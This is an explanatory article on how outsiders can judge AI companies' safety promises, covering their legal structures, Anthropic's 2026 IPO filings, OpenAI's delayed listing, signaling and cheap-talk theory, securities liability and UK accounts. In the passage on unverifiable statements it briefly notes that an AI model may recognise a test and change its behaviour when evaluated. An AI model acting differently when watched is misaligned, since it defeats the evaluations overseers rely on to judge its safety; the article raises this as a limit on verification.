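# What an AI Company's Openness Shows About Its Mission: Published Finances and Leaders' Direct Talk with Staff

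## What AI companies promise and whom they keep informed

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they exist for a public purpose as well as for profit. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot watch these companies at work, so they judge them largely on what the companies release about themselves. People often cite published documents about money and control, and leaders' candid talk with their own staff, as grounds for trust. How much these kinds of openness show depends on how the company worded its promise and on who receives which information.

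### The promises

A mission commitment is a company's promise to put a public purpose, such as safe AI, ahead of profit or speed in some situations. A company that depends on sales and investment could hardly promise to put safety first every time, so the argument is about which situations count.

Anthropic's purpose is written in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a US company files with the state where it incorporates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most kinds of paid work.

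Neither sentence contains the word "safety". Anthropic's nearest term is "responsible". OpenAI has explained that it planned to reach its goal "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", but that phrase describes a method and is not part of the mission. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that because the missions of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business don't explicitly mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." Fortune noted that OpenAI does bring up safety when it discusses its mission online, which helps readers understand the company's intentions but provides little basis for holding a board accountable.

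The wording of a company's mission can also change. The software developer Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's certificates and found that the 2021 version referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later one up to 2024 has the phrase about long-term benefit. He thought these changes much less interesting than OpenAI's, and they do look harmless, but anyone who quotes a mission should still give the date of the text.

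### The legal forms

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors may spend money on safety research or donate some of it, so long as they can defend the spending as good for the company and its owners in the long run. This legal structure alone does not require them to follow a mission statement. In the United States, an ordinary company that has not sold shares to the public can keep its accounts private. Once it lists on a stock exchange, it must publish them every quarter.

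A nonprofit has no owners, so it must spend any surplus on its purpose rather than pay it out to shareholders. Most US nonprofits file a yearly tax return with the Internal Revenue Service that anyone may read, which is how outsiders could follow OpenAI's mission statement from year to year. But a nonprofit cannot raise capital by selling shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than it could hope to get from donors. In 2019 it therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn from it.

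A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. It has shareholders and can list on an exchange, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC. This duty does not settle which interest prevails, so a promise to put safety *ahead* of profit goes further than the legal form does. PBC status itself also requires little public disclosure. Under Delaware law, a PBC must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it need not show that report to anyone else. Willison pointed out that a PBC also does not make the yearly public tax filing that a nonprofit makes. He could read Anthropic's old certificates only because Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained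 them from the state of Delaware and put them in a shared online folder.

OpenAI now combines two of these forms. According to OpenAI, its business has become a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a nonprofit with the same mission, the OpenAI Foundation. The directors of OpenAI's business therefore carry the same kind of duty as Anthropic's, with a nonprofit above them. Commentators sometimes miss this, as when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) calls Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Anthropic has no parent, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of its board.

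Some of the largest AI developers are units of larger listed companies. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk's xAI, which made the Grok chatbot, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Such units have no public shareholders of their own. The parent publishes accounts for the whole group, including its advertising or rocket business, and decides how much detail to give on AI beyond what the reporting rules require. The audited accounts can therefore run to hundreds of pages and contain little about the laboratory. Promises made by the head of the unit also depend on the parent's willingness to honour them.

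### Who learns what

Disclosure here means any information that a company releases about itself, whether or not the law requires it. Different audiences get very different amounts.

| Audience | What it normally learns | What it often lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Budgets, forecasts, major contracts and risks; directors can ask for more | A view of daily work that does not come through management |
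| Staff | Their own projects, internal announcements, what leaders tell them in meetings | Board papers and other teams' restricted work |
| Investors | Before a listing, whatever they negotiate; afterwards, the public filings | Internal debates and unfinished work |
| Regulators | Filings that the law requires, and documents they demand in an inquiry | Routine sight of decisions outside their remit |
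| Public | Press releases, research papers, filings by listed companies, leaks | Most of the above |

An audit is an outside accounting firm's examination of a company's accounts, which ends in an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. That opinion does not cover whether the company's AI models are safe.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The prospectus contains audited accounts and a list of risks. SEC staff review it, but the agency does not vouch for it. The front page of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A prospectus carries weight because investors can sue over a false statement in it that matters to the value of the shares.

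Employees often know things that the public does not, partly because companies hold all-hands meetings, to which they invite their whole staff. At an all-hands in August 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list its shares in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI had given the public no date. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the news got out because two people familiar with the remarks described them to CNBC. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing down its most advanced AI. The press reported this too within days, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

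Leaders tell staff such things partly because staff need them to plan their work. A remark in a meeting also feels less risky than a public statement to investors, though at a company of this size the difference may be small. OpenAI has more or less stopped trying to keep some secrets. In June, it disclosed that it had sent a draft prospectus to the SEC, explaining in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

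Employees also learn things that nobody announces, such as which team gets more computing power or whether a worrying test result delays a launch. A journalist or job candidate would do well to ask about these. But many employees at AI companies own shares or options, which gives them a reason to welcome good news, and leaders choose which figures to show them. Friar's slides showed fast growth in run-rate revenue, an unaudited figure that scales recent revenue up to a full year. Dina noted that in the quarter before that meeting, Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's for the first time and OpenAI's losses had widened sharply.

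### From private books to a public share sale

For most of their history, these companies showed the public almost nothing about their finances. OpenAI's nonprofit filed its tax returns, but its for-profit business had no duty to publish accounts, and neither did Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. What the public had was company announcements and press reports of figures that somebody had passed on. That changed in 2026:

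- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC.
- 8 June: OpenAI announced its own confidential draft.
- June: SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, sold shares to the public for the first time.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, and anyone could read its accounts.
- 18 November: The SEC declared the filing effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share for 980 million shares.
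- 19 November: Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange.

For almost five months, the SEC had a draft that the public could not see. This is normal under US rules, which let a company work through the SEC's comments in private before it commits to a sale. The company can still drop the plan without publishing its finances.

The sale brought in $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's IPO in June, which CBS News puts at $75 billion and Ma at $85 billion. Anthropic (2026) said in its pricing announcement that it was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares itself and existing shareholders the other 24 million or so. At $83 a share, that was roughly $79 billion for the company before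 fees and $2 billion for the earlier holders. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

OpenAI remains private. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference on 4 November that he believed the company would be ready to list in 2027 and, when asked, said it could go public that year. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, also reports that OpenAI was negotiating a private funding round of about $30 billion, partly as a cushion in case the listing is delayed. Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders cannot compare its accounts with Anthropic's on equal terms.

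### Three questions to ask of any statement

People who argue about whether an AI company is "transparent" or "trustworthy" often treat three questions as one: whether the company's statement is accurate, whether the company has acted on it, and whether it would still do so if that hurt its business.

Checking a company's accounts and checking its promises require different evidence. An audit can provide strong evidence that a revenue figure is accurate. Finding out whether a company has acted on a promise means looking at its decisions, such as what it released, what it held back and where it spent its money. The hardest question is whether it will keep the promise when doing so is expensive, because that situation may not have arisen yet and accurate accounts cannot settle the question in advance. Critics raised this question when Anthropic listed. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will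 put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports their view that being a public company will test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

OpenAI's decision to delay going public shows that outsiders can check a company's stated plans more easily than its reasons. On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune that events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out a listing that year. He was accurate about the timing, as OpenAI did not list alongside Anthropic in November. But in June, as Ma notes, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and a top consideration then was SpaceX's share price, which had jumped after its listing and quickly tumbled. Dina wrote in August that OpenAI had signalled it might wait to get a higher price. Safety may well have influenced Altman too, but outsiders have no way to tell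 how much.

OpenAI did postpone its share listing, but the delay alone doesn't make any model safer. Its effect on safety depends on how the company uses the extra time.

Waiting was not obviously expensive, either. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and Friar told staff that this gave the company flexibility on timing. By mid-November AI shares were falling, and Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, wrote that the delay was "seeming wiser by the day". A company with no interest in safety might also have chosen to wait. Barmann added that the delay could turn out badly, because demand for new shares can vanish quickly and OpenAI may need cash in 2027.

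## Turning a mission promise into something evidence can test

A promise to "put safety first" is hard to break because it doesn't commit a company to anything specific. If the company releases a risky model early, it can argue that a less careful rival would otherwise have released one first. To judge the promise, an outsider has to restate it so that a definite event would break it. Until then, no one can work out how much a speech, a filing or a decision should count for or against the company.

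### Rewriting the promise

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to turn out false and that evidence can make more or less likely to be true. Its sample claims range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". An auditor can check the first by comparing the written protocols with the company's records, but can't check the second this way because people disagree about what society's interests are. The paper found that AI developers' claims were often "too vague to be assessed" from public information.

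To make a promise testable, a company must specify an action, the condition under which it will take that action, a date, and what would count as breaking the promise. The condition needs the most care. A promise to test models before release is easy to keep when the tests fit the schedule, so a useful version also covers cases where testing would delay the release.

Take a real promise as raw material. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. This is already much better than "safety first", because it names an action. But a safety researcher can read test results that a salesperson never sees, so which employee sets the level? Here is a stricter version for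 an imaginary company, with made-up dates and numbers:

> From 31 March 2027, the company will give at least two outside evaluators the same access to its models, test results and internal safety discussions as its safety researchers have. Before the company releases a model more capable than those it already sells, the evaluators will have at least 30 days with it, even if this delays the launch. The company breaks the promise if it releases such a model sooner or withholds anything from the evaluators that its safety researchers can see.

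Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for a little more. They want every answer to name the person who owns the decision and to include a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should say so. The imaginary company could name the executive who signs off each release and publish how often the evaluators objected. It should also publish how many decisions changed after an objection, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of outright stops.

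The rewritten promise should be checked for loopholes and missing exceptions before anyone relies on it. A company could call its new model a "preview" and say that it has not gone on sale. It may also have a good reason for an exception, such as an urgent security fix. Both problems are easier to settle before a launch than during one. It also helps to ask the company whether it agrees with the rewritten promise, because otherwise it can later say it never promised that. If the company proposes a narrower version, that is the version to test.

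If the company releases a new model in May after giving the evaluators 12 days, it has broken the promise, whatever its reasons. If the evaluators finish before the product team is ready, the company has kept its promise without having to delay the release, so an outsider learns little about how it behaves under pressure. It would be stronger evidence if a rival launched on day 15 and the company still waited until day 30.

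### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Waiting while a rival launches is better evidence than keeping an easy promise because fewer uncommitted companies would do it. "Committed" here means that the company would keep the rewritten promise even when that is expensive. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a committed company would produce a piece of evidence than an uncommitted one:

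likelihood ratio = (chance of this evidence if the company is committed) ÷ (chance of this evidence if it is not)

To update a judgement, multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Even odds, or 1 to 1, are a probability of 50%. Odds of 4 to 1 in favor are a probability of 80%, or four cases out of five. The percentages in the table are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds.

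| Evidence | Committed companies | Uncommitted companies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of commitment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that safety comes first | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Does not say so | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Makes a large sacrifice for safety | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Does not make it | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

The statement is very weak evidence of commitment because nearly every company makes it, committed or not. The sacrifice is much stronger evidence, even though most committed companies in the table never make it. Leaving out a routine statement also changes the probability that a company is committed more than making it does.

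The conclusion still depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gives the company only a 10% chance of being committed has odds of 1 to 9, and the sacrifice raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A sceptic and an admirer can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the company.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, defines news by the same rule. A signal is good news if it becomes more likely as the truth gets better, and neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so an impressive document can be neutral.

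Nobody has a sample of AI companies already sorted into committed and uncommitted, so the percentages are guesses. Estimating them is still useful because people who look at a company's good deeds tend to ask only whether a committed company would do such things, and forget to ask how many uncommitted companies would too. Two people who disagree can also compare their estimates to find the source of the disagreement. Often they agree about the committed companies but differ over how many uncommitted ones would have done the same.

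It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Ten blog posts approved by the same communications department are far from independent, so together they may provide little more evidence than one. By comparison, ten independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the statement in the table, would raise a 50% probability to about 63%.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. Both act strategically, and their interests overlap only in part.

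Suppose a new model needs between 0 and 100 days of testing, with every number equally likely, and only the company knows the number. A regulator wants to require exactly that many days. The company wants 10 fewer, and both sides mind a large error much more than a small one. If the regulator believed any exact figure the company reported, the company would report 10 days fewer than the true number, and the regulator would soon stop believing its figures.

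A rough message can still be believable, though. Suppose the company reports either "less than 70 days" or "more than 70 days", and the regulator responds by requiring 35 or 85 days, the midpoint of each range. A company whose model needs 80 days would like 70, so it prefers 85 to 35. One whose model needs 60 would like 50, so it prefers 35 to 85. Neither has a reason to lie. With these numbers, no finer report is believable. Sobel and Crawford show that, much more generally, the sender in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, messages can carry more information as the two sides' interests become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is still true.

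This partial honesty depends on companies in different positions wanting different responses. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that when every kind of sender wants the same response, cheap talk conveys nothing. Job applicants all want the higher wage, so they would all choose whichever message earns it. Much the same is true when AI companies talk about their commitment, because committed and uncommitted companies both want customers, recruits and regulators to trust them. Talk about practical matters can be more reliable, since a chief executive who tells staff when a product will launch usually wants them to get the date right.

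A company can take a risk by making a public promise insincerely. If it speaks to the same audience for years, it can lose its reputation for honesty, and some false statements to investors are illegal. But its reputation suffers only if people can tell that it broke its word, so rewriting a vague promise in testable form makes it riskier to make insincerely.

### Sacrifices that may also be marketing

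Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn about ability when every applicant claims to have it. In his numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. The employer cannot tell the groups apart but can see how much education each worker has. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

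A less productive worker skips education if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. A more productive worker gets the education if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Between 1 and 2, the two groups make different choices and the employer's belief proves correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. The cost must therefore be harder to bear for those who lack the quality in question, however large it is.

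For an AI company, the difference can come from what it values. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that delaying a model costs any company $1 billion in sales and earns it trust worth $700 million. A company that does not care about safety would lose $300 million by waiting, so it launches. A committed company that values the extra safety at $500 million comes out $200 million ahead by its own reckoning, so it waits. The delay is then a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for a company without the commitment to copy.

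The obvious objection is that safety is good for business. Customers want AI that does not leak their data or embarrass them, and a reputation for caution attracts researchers. If the publicity from the delay were worth $1.2 billion rather than $700 million, both companies would wait, and no one could learn anything about either from the delay. Spence allowed for this in a footnote, where he included education's other possible returns, such as status, in the calculation. The relevant figure is therefore the net cost, after subtracting everything the company gains, and this also applies to Anthropic's postponement of a training run in late 2026.

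A sceptic can account for the objection by adjusting the likelihood ratio. If 30% of uncommitted companies would make the sacrifice for the publicity, rather than 10%, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33 and the probability that the company is committed falls from 80% to 57%. The sacrifice is then much weaker evidence, but still stronger than the statement.

A mission promise can have marketing value and still be sincere. Sobel points out that advertising can reveal quality if its marginal cost is lower for makers of good products than for makers of bad ones. Even a selfish company may provide real safety. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. That may be enough for a customer, but it is less reassuring to someone relying on the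 mission, because the motive weakens when buyers cannot see the quality or the company stops expecting those profits.

The best evidence therefore comes from cases where safety and marketing call for different things. A company might spend heavily to guard against a risk its customers never ask about, or turn down a profitable contract without announcing it. Such evidence is rarer, and outsiders often learn of it late, from former staff or court documents.

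A sacrifice may also be informative without making anything safer. In Spence's example, education doesn't make workers more productive, but it perfectly separates the more productive workers from the less productive ones. But a cheap software fix that every company adopts can prevent a lot of harm without showing which companies are committed.

### When silence is bad news

In the cheap-talk model, the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second line of research, in which people can check the information. There, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, so silence is evidence.

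Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom reached a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

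This result depends on conditions that often do not hold, so an unpublished document does not always mean that an AI company is hiding something damaging.

**Disclosure may be risky.** Publishing a full security assessment could help an attacker, and publishing research plans could help a rival. Even a company with excellent results may have reason to keep them private, so outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether the results are good or bad. Some of these reasons are excuses. One way to check is to ask for something less sensitive, such as the date of the assessment and the name of the firm that carried it out.

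**The statement may be impossible to verify.** Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. Some precise claims are hard to check too. Sobel notes that a pianist can prove her skill by playing well, but she cannot prove that she is unable to play better, because she might be holding back. Tests of AI have the same weakness, since a model that passes may have recognised the test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure can deal with a trade secret but works much less well when the system can detect an evaluation and change its behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires.

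Grossman suggests a way to handle some of these cases. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for proof of quality. An AI company could similarly agree to withdraw a model, or pay a fixed sum, if an outside body confirms a defined kind of incident.

**The audience may not expect disclosure.** The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information and notice when it is missing. OpenAI is still private, so its silence about its accounts is weak evidence about its finances, whereas a listed company that skipped a quarterly report would alarm investors. An outsider can partly create the expectation by publicly asking a specific question and setting a date for the reply. If the imaginary company in the earlier example has told nobody who its evaluators are by the end of April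 2027, its silence is a worse sign than it would have been before the company accepted a deadline.

The audience must also agree on what counts as good news. Sobel warns that a sender may not disclose everything if the sender and receiver rank the possibilities differently. A company may stay quiet about a long safety delay because investors would dislike it, even though its safety researchers would be pleased.

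### Verifiable claims in AI development

The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Brundage then worked at OpenAI, and the dozens of co-authors also came from other AI companies, universities and research institutes. Many AI developers had published ethical principles, and critics accused them of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft makers because of the laws, technical standards and institutions around them, and publicity about safety would not be enough.

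They made ten recommendations for building something similar around AI. The institutional ones include outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and sharing information about accidents. The software ones include logs that let an investigator reconstruct what happened. The hardware ones include measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses, which would help outsiders check how a company allocates its resources. Outside audits are particularly useful where secrecy is legitimate, because an auditor can see confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

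The paper also borrowed a method from aviation and nuclear safety called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. For the imaginary company, the claim is that the evaluators had full access for 30 days. The evidence might be access logs and a signed statement from each evaluator. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and writing it out exposes gaps. Logs can show that the evaluators opened 400 files, for example, but not that the company showed them every relevant file. Somebody would have to check that by comparing the evaluators' permissions with those of a staff safety researcher.

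Brundage and colleagues did not think verification was enough. Some important claims cannot be verified, and a company can keep a precise promise that was not worth much.

Later work has taken up several of these ideas. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes tools that turn broad principles into scores, for use by developers assessing themselves or by outside auditors. Scores make comparison easier, but a score based on a company's own answers is still the company's own statement. Schnabl and colleagues proposed "attestable audits" in 2025, which run safety tests inside protected hardware so that outsiders can verify them. Other researchers have scored AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House.

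*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor. It extends the idea from single claims about AI systems to the whole company, so auditors would also look at how the company makes safety decisions, how it divides its computing power and what its staff tell them in interviews. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

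The 2026 paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change, which in AI can happen within days or weeks. If the imaginary company changes its model in June, the evaluators' findings from May may no longer apply to what it is selling.

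## Finding the financial documents and knowing what each one proves

Most of the documents an outsider needs are free. The SEC's online database, EDGAR, holds the public filings of companies that sell shares to the US public. Companies House, the UK's company register, holds British companies' accounts. The Internal Revenue Service posts nonprofits' tax returns, and Delaware sells copies of certificates of incorporation. A revenue figure is more trustworthy in some of these documents than in others, because the checks on it and the penalties for getting it wrong differ a lot.

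### The prospectus

A company files a prospectus only when it sells shares to the public, so years may pass between one and the next. The auditor, SEC staff and the investment banks that sell the shares all examine the company, the banks because investors can sue them too. The SEC sends the company written questions about its drafts and publishes those letters, with the replies, no sooner than 20 business days after it declares the filing effective. Anthropic's letters will therefore be published in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

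The final prospectus, which a company files after it sets the share price, is the one to cite. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October has blanks for the price and the number of shares, and a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Earlier versions are still worth comparing with the final one. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* estimated how quickly SpaceX's AI computing centres pay for themselves, using a passage that the company had cut.

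The main gap comes from the legal test for what a company must include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. A safety problem that could lose the company its largest customer is material, but a problem that would mainly hurt people outside the company may not be, unless it is likely to bring lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

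### Which false statements carry liability

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a prospectus unusually risky to falsify. People who bought the shares can sue if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove anyone lied on purpose, and they usually do not have to show they read the document. Directors and banks can defend themselves by proving they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense.

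The damages an investor can recover are limited. Suppose somebody buys shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83 and sues when they are worth $50. The claim is for $33 a share, but if the company proves that a general market slump caused $20 of the fall, the buyer can recover only $13 a share.

A broader fraud rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers almost any statement connected with buying or selling shares, including those made in interviews and private fundraising. It is harder for investors to use because they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for deliberate fraud.

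Mission statements mostly escape both rules. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and states that one special share held by the co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. An investor could check the share's voting power against the certificate of incorporation, but it is hard to think of a document that would prove the statement about AI safety false. Courts call vague, upbeat statements "puffery" and usually treat them as immaterial, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them.

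Shareholders of the investment bank Goldman Sachs spent over a decade in court over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2010 the SEC had accused the bank of misleading buyers of a mortgage investment. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should consider how generic such a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a group. An AI company that writes "safety comes first" makes much the same kind of statement.

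The words "we believe" give a company more, but not complete, protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still mislead investors by leaving out how it formed the opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when it has not consulted a lawyer. An AI company that says it believes its model is safe, but has skipped the tests an investor would expect, might mislead investors in the same way.

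A 1995 law generally protects a listed company from liability for a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts often reach a similar result when the warnings in a prospectus are specific enough. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, opens with a notice that covers forecasts of its computing capacity and run-rate revenue and warns that such statements "are not guarantees".

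Risk warnings inform investors about what could go wrong and make it harder for them to complain when it does. A company that warns that its mission may reduce its profits is being candid, but its lawyers would probably want that warning in the prospectus even if its executives had no intention of giving up any profit, so the warning is weak evidence of commitment to the mission. The length of the risk list is also a poor measure of how worried the executives are.

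SpaceX adds that its discussion of risks "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred". A disclaimer like that doesn't always protect a company from lawsuits. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. When a company writes that something "could" happen, it is worth checking whether it already has. A new warning also deserves more attention than one that has been in the company's filings for years.

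### Annual and quarterly reports

A listed US company files an annual report, Form 10-K, with audited accounts. After each of the first three quarters it files a shorter Form 10-Q, which the auditor reviews but does not audit. It reports major events in between, usually within four business days. A newly listed company normally has 90 days after its financial year ends to file the annual report, so the deadline for a December year-end is the end of March.

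The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Investors who sue over these reports generally have to use the fraud rule, so a company faces less liability for an honest mistake in them than for one in a prospectus.

The newest report is not always enough. SpaceX's third-quarter report refers readers to its June-quarter report and final prospectus for the full risk factors, so someone who read only the latest filing would miss most of them.

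### UK company accounts

Every UK limited company must file accounts each year, even if it is private and foreign-owned. A private company has nine months from the end of its financial year to file. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists 30 September as the deadline for a year that ended in December. Larger companies generally need an audit, and directors commit an offence if they approve accounts that they know break the rules.

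These accounts can provide information about a business that publishes little in its home country. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the unit employed 110 people on average and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards. The £2.3 million average may not reflect typical pay, because a few very large share awards can raise it.

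Google DeepMind's UK accounts are easier to misread, because its turnover is what other Alphabet companies paid for research and development, including an agreed profit margin. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, turnover fell by 13%, from £1,527 million to £1,325 million. This does not show that the laboratory shrank, and staff and related costs rose by 22%, to just over £1 billion. All other expenses fell from about £564 million to £102 million. The directors attribute the overall drop in expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group, but do not specify what the charges were for. The £174 million profit depends heavily on how Alphabet companies bill each other, so it does not measure how well DeepMind's AI sells.

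The UK company is also distinct from the laboratory. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce. Its equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000, so the computers that train Google's models must be in another company's accounts. Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory, was not one of the company's two directors that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the directors wrote that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company".

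Ernst & Young audited the accounts and concluded that they give a true and fair view. But UK rules let a subsidiary like this one leave out its cash flow statement, its senior managers' pay and its dealings with wholly owned sister companies. The auditor also addressed its report only to the company's members, which here means its parent.

### AI units inside group accounts

The parent company's accounts do not fill the gap. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the group's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $127.58 billion, including $96.3 billion from Google Services and $30.71 billion from Google Cloud. Both divisions sell AI. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, last updated for September 2025, lists consumer AI subscriptions under Services and Gemini Enterprise under Cloud.

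Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", a category that also includes philanthropy, severance pay and certain fines and legal settlements. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet put its research on frontier models, the most advanced kind, in the same category. Outsiders therefore cannot subtract Gemini's cost from its revenue or find out how much of that cost went on safety.

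Alphabet has an ordinary reason for not splitting the cost of its AI models among its businesses. The same models serve its search engine, cloud customers and phones, so any split would be partly arbitrary. US accounting rules also require a company to report its divisions the way its top executives review them, so an internal reorganisation can change what the public sees.

Readers can learn even less from accounts about a laboratory's independence. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, reports that Google did not replace Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive when he gave up the post in August. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports to Google's chief executive as a senior vice president. Three engineers told Nolan that this meant the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research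 autonomy. Alphabet's accounts could be the same whether the engineers or Google are right.

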